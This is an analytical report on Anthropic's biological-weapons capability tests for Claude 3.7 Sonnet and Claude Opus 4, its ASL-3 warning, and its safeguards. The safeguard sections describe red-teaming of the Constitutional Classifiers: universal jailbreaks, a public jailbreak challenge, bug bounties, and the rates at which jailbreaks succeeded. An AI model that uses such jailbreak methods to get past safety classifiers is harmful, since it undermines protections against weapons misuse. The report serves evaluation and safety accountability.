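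Anthropic had also run LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools. Such tools had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) with sequences in the US institute's tests, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have scored higher with them too, at least on the sequence questions. Longer thinking did little to make up for the lack of tools, as it improved only the protocol results.

### What did the experts think?

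For the red-teaming, Deloitte's specialists spent three days in long conversations with Claude, posing as people who needed help with difficult problems in weapons development. They tested both helpful-only and standard versions, looking for where the model would help an attacker overcome an obstacle and where it would mislead him. Anthropic asked them for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. The exercise had no score to compare with a threshold.

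Their findings suggested that it would not. The model was somewhat better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), but it still made critical errors that would have prevented success in the real world. Some experts thought it made too many critical mistakes to get anyone through the whole process, while others emphasized notable improvements in its knowledge of certain parts.

Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice at key steps than before and made fewer mistakes at critical ones. The model could also keep up longer conversations about a complete task and made complex problems quicker to solve. But when Anthropic looked at a task from beginning to end, the model still made several critical errors, which limited the total help it could provide.

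Conversations like these can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a question set. One weakness is that a specialist may recognise an error that a novice would follow, or may get a good answer from the model by asking a question that a novice would not know to ask. The uplift trial handles this better because its participants had to decide for themselves what to ask and what to believe.

The experts' report agrees with the results of the uplift trial, but the agreement is weaker evidence because Deloitte was involved in both. It conducted the red-teaming and marked the plans in the trial. It also helped to develop the virology tasks, helped to collect the expert answers for the VCT, and supplied the people who wrote the knowledge questions. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is the only one of the six tests in which Deloitte has no reported part. If Deloitte's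 specialists were wrong about which errors would make an attacker's plan fail, for example, the same mistake could have affected several results.

### Which version of the model did the scores describe?

Anthropic changed its procedure with this release by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout training, partly to see how dangerous capabilities developed over time and partly to find out early whether its tests would work with extended thinking. It generally repeated the tests on each of the six snapshots, with extended thinking both on and off where possible. When it could not cover everything, it prioritized the later snapshots, which were more likely to resemble the finished model.

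Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score from any snapshot on each test, so the scores they saw may together have been better than any single snapshot's. If one snapshot did best on the virology tasks and another on the knowledge questions, they would see both of the best scores, as though one model had earned them. This makes them less likely to underestimate the released model because of an unlucky result or a weak snapshot.

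Outside readers mostly have the final model's scores instead, which could matter for the virology tasks. If 69.7% is the final model's score, an earlier snapshot would have needed only about ten more points to pass the rule-in threshold. There is no sign that any snapshot did, but the published figures don't exclude it.

The uplift trials are the main exception to the procedure, because Anthropic did not repeat them on the released model. Anthropic says the Sepal participants used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it identifies only one of them as helpful-only. That is hard to reconcile with the system card's description of a model "with safeguards removed", unless Anthropic had removed the other version's safeguards in some other way. If that version still refused some requests, the Sepal scores may understate how much a model without refusals could help.

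To justify applying the trial results to the released model, Anthropic checked that the final version's scores on all the automated tests fell within the distribution of scores for the snapshot the participants had used. This check is reasonable and would probably have caught a large jump in capability. A new trial would have taken much longer, because Anthropic would have needed new participants and Deloitte would have had to mark another set of plans.

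But the automated tests are not very good at detecting differences in how well a model guides a confused novice through 12 hours of work. On the VCT, Anthropic could see little difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were released four months apart. Two snapshots of the same model could easily get similar scores and still differ in how well they guide a novice. The released model was most likely about as helpful as the previews, but Anthropic inferred this from other tests rather than measuring it.

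### Which tests could still rule out the threshold?

Anthropic stated that LAB-Bench was no longer a valid rule-out test and that the virology tasks could not rule out ASL-3 on their own. For the other tests, comparing the score with the threshold shows whether they could still help rule it out. Only the uplift trial and the knowledge questions still gave results on the safe side of a numerical threshold. People have to grade the answers in both, so they are slower to repeat than a multiple-choice test and harder to run on every snapshot of a new model.

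The two tests also differ in how close the model came to the limit. On the knowledge questions, it would have had to beat the experts on ten more of the 33 questions, far more than the known variation in marking. In the uplift trial, a fall of six or seven points in the control group's average would have brought the ratio up to its limit. The uplift trial's result is therefore less secure, although it is the better proxy for the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns what people with basic training can do with a model's help. Anthropic's case for ASL-2 relied on the critical failures in every plan as well as on the ratio.

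| Test | Threshold | Result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Could it rule out CBRN-3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of weapons plans | Uplift ratio of 2.8 or less for acceptable risk; average score of 80% as an indication of ASL-3 | Ratio of about 2.1; averages of 50% and 57%; critical failures in every plan | Still able to |
| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% to rule out; above 80% to rule in | 69.7% | Unable to |
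| Virology Capabilities Test | Consistent expert level in every branch | Above the human baseline | Unable to |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 | Still able to |
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level or better on all four parts | Above human level on cloning, near it on two parts, below it on figures; declared saturated | Unable to |
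| Expert red-teaming | No fixed threshold | Better advice, but still critical errors | Never meant to on its own |

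## What did Anthropic warn in February 2025, and on what grounds?

Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds for ASL-2 safeguards to remain appropriate. In the same system card, it warned that, based on its recent CBRN testing, it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

The policy did not require Anthropic to publish a forecast. The company said it did so because it expected most frontier models to soon become similarly hard to assess, and it wanted to share what it had learned about testing and safeguards. Other developers were therefore part of the intended audience.

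The warning was about whether the next model would need the safeguards. It would need them if it crossed the threshold or if Anthropic could not rule out that it had. The word "may" makes the warning vaguer. Taken literally, it means Anthropic thought it fairly likely that the next model would possibly need the safeguards, but Anthropic probably meant that the model was fairly likely to need them.

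### Can both conclusions be true?

The first statement is about the present model, and the second is about the next one. Both can be true if Anthropic expected the next model's improvement to be large compared with the present model's distance from the threshold.

A moderate improvement could be enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, because the policy puts the burden on Anthropic to show that a model is "sufficiently" far below the CBRN-3 threshold. For example, if dangerous capability could be measured on a single scale with the threshold at 100, and Anthropic wanted a margin of 20 points, a model at 70 would pass. A successor 15 points better would be at 85, still below the threshold but inside the margin, so it would need ASL-3 safeguards. Nobody has such a scale, and the policy gives no figure for the margin.

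A successor could also lose its ASL-2 status with hardly any improvement in its real ability to help an attacker. Only two of the tests with numerical thresholds still gave reassuring results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the next model did slightly better and one of those tests stopped being informative, Anthropic would have less evidence that the model was below the threshold and might want a larger margin to compensate.

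So the two conclusions are consistent. Together they imply either that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already near the point where the case for ASL-2 would fail or that Anthropic expected its next model to be much better at biology, or some of both, though the company did not say which.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on several of the biology tests, which gave little reason to expect a big jump from the next model. If that model had improved as little, it might well have stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic presumably knew something about the next model's size and training, and it had seen test results that it considered too sensitive to publish. Either could have justified expecting a larger jump, but Anthropic cited neither as a reason for the warning.

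### The reasons in the system card

Anthropic mentioned two trends when it explained its decision: better performance in every domain it had tested, and some uplift in the trials with human participants.

The domains were CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy, meaning the ability to do software engineering and AI research without help. The gains outside biology were modest. In cybersecurity tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, while its predecessor solved 11 and 2. It completed 23% of a set of harder software tasks, less than half the share Anthropic would have counted as reaching the threshold. On another set of research engineering tasks, its improvement was so small that Anthropic considered it within the range of noise.

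These results are weak evidence about biological weapons. A model that gets better at hacking exercises may also be getting better at biology, since general improvements in reasoning help with both. But Anthropic had tested biology directly, so it didn't need to infer that from the other two domains, and it based the warning on the CBRN tests alone.

The uplift is more relevant because it was not very far below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk. But it was similar to the previous model's, so the trial is better evidence that Claude models were already at a worrying level than that they were improving quickly. That would still support the warning, since a model near the limit needs only a small improvement to exceed it.

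A third reason, possibly the best, is that Anthropic's two internal teams went through extra rounds of review before the decision. Anthropic did not list this among its reasons for the warning. It attributed the extra rounds to the difficulty of assessing a model with "increased capabilities relevant to the capability threshold", and called the process its most rigorous to date. If ASL-2 took this much work to justify for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be even harder to justify for a somewhat better model.

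Some of the extra work may have been needed only to make sense of unfamiliar data, since extended thinking and testing six snapshots during training were both new. Anthropic did not publish the reports or say what the teams had disagreed about. It mentioned "real-world experiments we previously conducted" as part of the evidence but did not say in that passage what they were. Outsiders could see that the decision had been difficult but could not judge how close it had been.

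### How did outside readers take the warning?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the release in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*. He called the safety work "world-class" and thought the model looked safe, but titled one section "ASL-3 is Coming Soon, and With That Comes Actual Risk". He accepted both the ASL-2 decision and the warning.

Mowshowitz based his view mostly on how close the scores already were to the limits. The uplift ratio was below the threshold, "but not by all that much", and the score on the long virology tasks was near the middle of the range where Anthropic could draw no conclusion. He noted that benchmarks tend to saturate, and worried that participants in the trial had less software support around the model than would soon be available. He also noticed little progress on several other tests since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), but this did not make him doubt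 the warning.

His point about software support suggests another way the remaining gap could shrink. A model's weights stay the same after release, but people find better ways to use it, so even Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have become more helpful to an attacker than it was in the tests.

Mowshowitz also collected reactions from other readers, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who reported that the next Claude model had a "substantial probability" of "meeting ASL-3". Wildeford explained ASL-3 as a level at which models substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. His claim was stronger than Anthropic's prediction that it might need better safeguards. The company could need them without having found the model to be that dangerous.

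The policy writer Dean Ball thought OpenAI had given basically the same message, less openly, in the system card for its o3-mini model, and Wildeford agreed. Luca Righetti, who researches AI and biological risk, wrote that both companies were warning of a significant chance that their next models would hit chemical and biological risk thresholds. He praised OpenAI for consistently publishing such results and welcomed the greater detail from Anthropic.

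Two companies reached similar conclusions within weeks of each other, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's warning was a quirk of its own tests. But their conclusions were not fully independent, because the major companies shared at least one of the main biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test. If high scores on that test exaggerate the real danger, both companies could have overestimated it for the same reason.

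Like Wildeford, Righetti thought the warning was about dangerous capability. Anthropic's wording made this an easy mistake, since most people would assume that a model "requires" stricter safeguards because it has become more dangerous. The policy also allowed stricter safeguards as a precaution, but a reader of the system card would have had to know the policy well to think of that.

### What did Anthropic say in March?

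Anthropic returned to the subject at least three times the following month. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) reported "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It expected many AI systems to have growing implications for national security in the coming years. The trade publication eWeek reported this as "disturbing improvements" in *Anthropic Warns White House*.

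Anthropic sounds more alarmed in the submission than in the system card, where it had described several biology test results as comparable with the previous model's. Both descriptions are defensible, since the red-teamers did find better advice at important steps. But Anthropic was asking the government to build up its ability to test AI systems, and evidence of rapid progress supported that request. It wrote that exercises with the American and British institutes had validated its findings, but the footnote cites the June 2024 announcement of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic says the institutes also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that it used their analysis in its ASL decision.

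On 10 March, Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he summarised the company's position on its latest model as "isn't ASL-3 yet but it's getting there". He said of ASL-3, "We may actually hit that this year." This added a rough date to the February warning, but even after a full round of testing, his public estimate had hardly changed since November, when he said he would not be surprised by ASL-3 in 2025.

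Amodei also set a higher bar for ASL-3 than the policy does. He described a model that would let an unskilled person, by talking to it and following its instructions, do things that currently require a PhD in virology. He thought this could raise the number of people capable of such destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. The CBRN-3 threshold only requires that a model significantly help people who already have a basic scientific background. A model could therefore reach the policy's threshold well before it matched Amodei's description.

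He also explained the reasoning behind early warnings, saying that if Anthropic is worried about what someone might do with "model six", it hopes to see early signs in "model five". Developers and governments can test a model before release, but in his view nobody truly knows what it can do until a million people are using it.

Anthropic made its fullest statement on 19 March, when it published the Frontier Red Team's account of its work over the previous year. The team saw "early warning" signs of rapid progress in abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. It reported that models had undergraduate-level skills in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but judged that they did not yet substantially raise the risks to national security. The models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

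The post gave better evidence of a trend than the system card had, because it covered a year of progress instead of comparing two consecutive models. In that time Claude had overtaken the virology experts. In cybersecurity, it had gone from solving less than a quarter of a set of challenges designed for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public test, its success rate within five attempts had risen from about 5% to about a third. This progress makes the February warning easier to understand, because the gains in biology had been large over several models, even if a single new model might show little improvement over the last.

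Even with a year-long trend, we can't tell how much the next model will improve. The virology test measures how well a model answers questions, so a score even further above the experts' would be little evidence of whether a novice could succeed in the laboratory.

Anthropic concluded, partly from the biology research, that its models were "getting closer" to the capability threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards. It wrote that this had prompted it to invest more in having the security measures ready in time. Unlike the February warning, this statement was about capability, and it mentioned neither the next model nor a probability. It was also a much weaker claim than saying the models had a substantial chance of reaching the threshold soon, since any improvement would bring them closer.

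When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it described the February warning in softer terms, saying it had acknowledged a "very real possibility" that "near future models" might warrant ASL-3 protections. The original warning had referred specifically to the next model and called the probability substantial.

### How good was the warning as a forecast?

In the warning, Anthropic named a particular set of safeguards and tied it to its next model, which is more than most companies tell the public about unreleased products. But it gave no percentage, and "substantial" is vague enough that people who put the chance anywhere from 25% to 75% could have endorsed the sentence. If the next model had stayed under ASL-2, Anthropic could have said that it had never called the need for those safeguards likely.

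The forecast gave no date either. Its deadline was the release of the next model, and Anthropic controlled when that happened. The term "next model" was not completely clear, because the company had announced two models together in October 2024. If it did so again and only one needed ASL-3 safeguards, readers could disagree about which one the forecast referred to.

A more serious weakness is that Anthropic didn't name a test result that would confirm the warning. The system card contained several numerical thresholds, so Anthropic could have predicted, for instance, that the next model would exceed an uplift ratio of 2.8 or score above 80% on the long virology tasks. Outsiders could then have checked the prediction against the next system card. Instead, the forecast depended on Anthropic's own decision, and a cautious company could make the forecast come true by choosing the stricter safeguards.

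A percentage would have helped outsiders decide how to respond. A government office might wait if the chance was 10%, but start preparing for a new kind of risk if it was 70%. However, a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

Anthropic had less need for an exact probability. If the next model required the safeguards and they weren't ready, Anthropic might have had to hold the model back, so it made sense to start preparing even if the chance of needing them was only one in five.

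## What did Anthropic prepare before Claude Opus 4 was released?

Anthropic had begun building ASL-3 safeguards well before it warned in February 2025 that its next model might need them. By then it had published a plan, developed its main new defence against misuse and invited outsiders to attack that defence. After the warning, it decided to use the safeguards on its next top model even if tests had not shown they were needed. It also tried the new defence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

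| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic describes two-person approval for access to model weights |
| 2024 | Earlier bug bounty for jailbreaks |
| 15 October 2024 | Outline of the planned ASL-3 safeguards |
| November 2024 | Research on repairing defences quickly after a jailbreak |
| January 2025 | Research paper on Constitutional Classifiers |
| Early February 2025 | Public challenge to break the classifiers |
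| **24 February 2025** | **Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the warning** |
| After 24 February (no exact date published) | Decision to apply ASL-3 to the next most advanced model |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 of the RSP |
| Before the May release (no exact date published) | Bug bounty for the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 of the RSP, with a narrower security standard |
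| 22 May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

### Work begun before the warning

When version 2.0 of the RSP took effect in October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its future ASL-3 safeguards. The outline had four layers of defence against misuse: controls on who could use the model and how, classifiers to check requests and answers in real time, slower classifiers to check them afterwards, and procedures for finding and fixing jailbreaks. All four were part of the launch of Claude Opus 4 seven months later.

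The security plans were also close to the final version. They included two-person approval for access to model weights, limits on what software could run on employees' computers, and decoys to catch intruders. Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place. The October list did not include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which is an important control.

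The main new defence against misuse was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous information. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but related to the threats it worries about. It then generated artificial questions and answers of each kind to train the classifiers. A classifier trained only on dangerous examples would probably block a lot of ordinary biology too.

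Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. An ordinary jailbreak may get only one forbidden answer out of a model. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single answer would not help much.

In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al.) reported the first large test of the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got most of the questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

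Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic noted that universal jailbreaks had previously been easy for almost anyone to use, but now even a skilled person needed days to find one.

These tests are only indirect evidence about the safeguards on Opus 4. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be less robust than the ones in the public challenge, because they are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. They also cover biological weapons but not chemical ones, and some harmful answers are harder to block than others.

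In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic claimed to have made "significant progress" towards ASL-3 readiness. This was clearly true of the classifiers, which outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking. The claim is harder to check for the security controls, because Anthropic has not published when it introduced most of them.

### What changed after the warning?

The most important step after February was Anthropic's decision to put the stronger protections on its "next, most advanced model", even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic wrote that it made this decision after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wanted to have the protections ready before the policy might require them, and to start improving them through use.

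Anthropic did not publish the date of the decision. Its launch announcement placed it "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4", which sounds later than "following that launch" but could describe the same day. Anthropic's teams had more than two months to work towards a definite goal if the decision came in early March, but only weeks if it came in May. Either way, they were finishing a system they had started the year before.

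The decision made the preparations less dependent on the tests of Opus 4. Its wording is also consistent with what happened in May, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections only to the more capable of its two new models.

The policy was probably a bigger cause of this work than the February warning. In a 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave its work on the ASL-3 Deployment Standard as an example. The company had been subject to some version of that standard since 2023. The test results may have added urgency, since Anthropic said in March that the results had prompted it to invest more in security.

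Anthropic also added a CBRN-4 threshold in version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March. It could then check Opus 4 against a definite standard when it had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

Some critics thought this fell short of an earlier promise. On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that the current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the current policy lacks. He was right about the tests, but Anthropic had dropped that promise openly and explained the change in the policy's changelog.

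Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses, with the security company HackerOne. It put the new ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet so that people could attack the defences before Opus 4 was public. Researchers from the 2024 bounty took part. Rewards in the programme that Anthropic describes range from $1,500 to $26,000, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that work on more questions and give better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour.

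The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. Finding them before the launch was useful, but the bounty tested the classifiers on an older model, so it could not show exactly how they would perform on Opus 4. After the release, Anthropic made the bounty ongoing and moved it to the new model.

### Safeguards against misuse

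The ASL-3 Deployment Standard does not specify how well the defences must withstand persistent misuse. Anthropic interpreted it as a duty to identify and significantly obstruct the most likely ways AI could help someone acquire and use a weapon. It acknowledged that the standard could also be read as requiring protection against unlikely routes, or safeguards that never fail, but rejected these stricter readings because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

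That is a sensible way to run a product, since no classifier is perfect. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. It also kept its evidence on two of the seven detailed requirements internal: its full threat models and its documentation of the safeguards on partners' platforms.

At launch, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering adding some other CBRN threats. It did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

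Shortly before the release, Anthropic ran automated tests of the classifiers. The classifiers blocked every item from an internal uplift trial about planning an attack, 72% of the items from the Virology Capabilities Test, and 65% of those from WMDP, a public set of questions that serve as proxies for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything in the two public tests, which, for safety reasons, leave out the questions that matter most to its threat model.

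Anthropic also compared the new classifiers with the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. On a set of past attacks from a bug bounty, the new classifiers scored 98.3% and the old ones 93.1%. This suggests that Anthropic did not lose much protection by making the classifiers use less compute. But Anthropic already knew about these attacks, and a determined attacker would look for new ones.

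Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, so it added slower monitoring behind the classifiers. The monitoring models have more time and computing power than the real-time classifiers, so they can catch things the classifiers miss. They can alert Anthropic to a new jailbreak, but they can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Outside firms also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

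Anthropic then has to repair the defences quickly. One method, from a 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, is to have a language model write many variations of a newly found jailbreak and then train the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on variations of the older half and testing on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

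The improvement also made the classifier more likely to block ordinary users by mistake. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of harmless material it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more training examples of harmless advanced biology could probably fix this. Making a new classifier took less than an hour, but testing and deploying it could take days.

Some people, such as scientists who study dangerous pathogens, have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt them after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, keeps its systems secure and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

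Anthropic did not claim these layers would stop every jailbreak. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 70 days a year at the upper end. Anthropic considered this acceptable because an attacker who needs steady help for weeks or months would keep losing access, and because jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic admitted it was less sure of its protection against someone who needed only a little help.

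Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but they have since become a minimum for later models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections when its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

### Safeguards against theft

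Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect the model's weights. Many are standard practice at companies that take security seriously. For example, employees' computers block programs that are not on an approved list, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review.

Two-person approval is meant to stop one stolen account, or one employee acting alone, from exposing the weights. Anyone who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person. The permission expires automatically.

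The limit on outbound data, which Anthropic calls an egress bandwidth control, is more unusual. Model weights are very large, so a slow connection makes them hard to steal. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes an hour could leave the system, a thief would need more than four days to copy them all, and Anthropic would have that long to notice.

Anthropic called this control "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were presumably not yet that low when it released Opus 4. It also said its initial implementation of the ASL-3 safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it planned to reduce the number of exceptions to its security controls.

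The policy had estimated that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2%. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. The standard required only plans for auditing the security programme, so Anthropic could meet it before an independent audit had confirmed that the finished controls worked.

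### Did Anthropic lower the security standard to meet the deadline?

Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about insiders, the people whose jobs may help them steal the weights. The table compares the footnote in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March) | Version 2.2 (14 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the standard covers | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", from insiders without access to systems that process model weights |
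| Risk it leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | State-compromised insiders, and any insider who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access |
| Further protection | As part of preparations for ASL-4 | As part of preparations for "higher security levels" |

The new footnote classes insiders as "sophisticated" based on their access, regardless of skill. An employee with no unusual abilities and no link to a foreign state would qualify if he could request access to the right system. Version 2.1 excluded only a narrow group of people working for a state, so the change was larger than the similar wording suggests. The main text of both versions still lists "internal employees" among the threats the standard covers.

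Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog. It thought the danger at the CBRN-3 threshold came from many people getting access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

On 23 May, the day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He welcomed the new safeguards but objected to a company relaxing its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He noted that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights, so the exception might cover a large share of its technical staff. He also doubted that a company could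 be well protected against organised criminals if it did not have to guard against misuse of its own employees' access.

The timing of the change made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when the company found that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. He asked why Anthropic would otherwise have changed the standard. He also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late review might have found a problem that the company covered with such measures until the policy changed.

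Anthropic posted the new version, a marked-up copy of the changes and its reasons for them on its website, but did not mention the change in its launch announcement, so "quietly" is only partly fair. In the announcement, Anthropic listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it still had to improve. Its protection against such insiders was therefore incomplete, though this does not show that it would have failed the old standard.

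The change also reduced what Anthropic had to prove, but not necessarily the protections it had in place. Two-person approval, for example, still makes it harder for a single employee to take the weights. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that theft matters less than jailbreaks when the risk is amateurs making biological weapons. He was more worried about the policy's threshold for AI that can automate AI research, because the same security standard applies there and competitors would have stronger reasons to steal such a model.

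Anthropic had given its reasons in its changelog before Greenblatt's criticism, and it later replied in a related dispute. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic could not protect its weights from corporate spies at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the concern.

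A second reply, apparently from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, also relied on the May footnote. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, so he considered the threat Habryka described to be outside the standard. He said his main concern at this capability level was individual terrorists and small groups, and that he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

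Habryka and the people he had consulted thought "insider" meant Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Six months after the change, informed readers still disagreed about whom the footnote covered. Greenblatt had been right that outsiders could not judge how much it weakened the standard. Without Anthropic's internal security assessments, they still can't tell whether the company met the old standard.

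## Why was Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3?

Anthropic had already decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next top model, even if it had not determined that the model needed them. To release Claude Opus 4 without them, Anthropic's policy required it to show that the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. Opus 4 did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some biology tests and about the same on others, and after testing it, the company concluded that it could not show this.

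Anthropic did make that case for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released on the same day under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 is a useful comparison because the company ran the same ASL-3 biology tests on both models.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of weapons plans: average score with the model (25% without) | None stated | 63% | 42% |
| Trial of weapons plans: uplift ratio | 2.8 or less for acceptable risk; 5 or more for significant additional risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
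| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% to rule out; above 80% to rule in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level or better on all four parts | Reached on three, far below on figures | Approaching human level |
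| Expert red-teaming | No fixed threshold | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

The ASL-3 biology results in the system card have not changed since the release. Anthropic revised the card in July and September 2025, but its changelog lists only a new footnote, formatting fixes and corrected results for a set of impossible coding tasks.

### The uplift trial

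For this round, Anthropic recruited outside participants through Sepal AI and a second contractor, Mercor. The task was much the same as in February, and each group had 8 to 10 people. Participants with a model could use extended thinking and Claude's research tools. Deloitte graded the plans again but had updated its rubric, so the averages are not directly comparable with those published in February.

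The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 average was therefore about 2.5 times the control group's. To reach the limit of 2.8, people with Opus 4 would have needed to average 70%, or the control group would have had to average 22.5%.

Every participant made at least one critical error, so nobody wrote a plan that would have worked. But according to Anthropic's September 2025 post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group. An attacker with fewer errors to correct is closer to success, even if a single remaining error would still ruin the attempt.

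It is less clear what result would have shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that a ratio of 5, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Epoch AI and *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a long review of the release, pointed out that a ratio of 5 would have required an average score of 125%. The system card does not say whether scores can exceed 100%. A commenter who appears to work for Anthropic replied that the company knew the metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

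Anthropic does not define "raw uplift". If it means the difference between the two averages, Opus 4's was 38 points. A difference of 80 points would also be impossible because it would require an average of 105%, so the trial could have ruled out a model's need for ASL-3 but could not have confirmed it. If "raw uplift" means the average score of people with the model, it is the same 80% criterion that Anthropic used in February, and Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

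### Results from the other tests

The strongest sign that Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold came from the long virology tasks. Anthropic now had two, and Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of them, above the 80% that Anthropic had set for ruling in ASL-3 capabilities. Anthropic did not point this out, but it wrote that the model's higher performance on both tasks "increases our level of concern".

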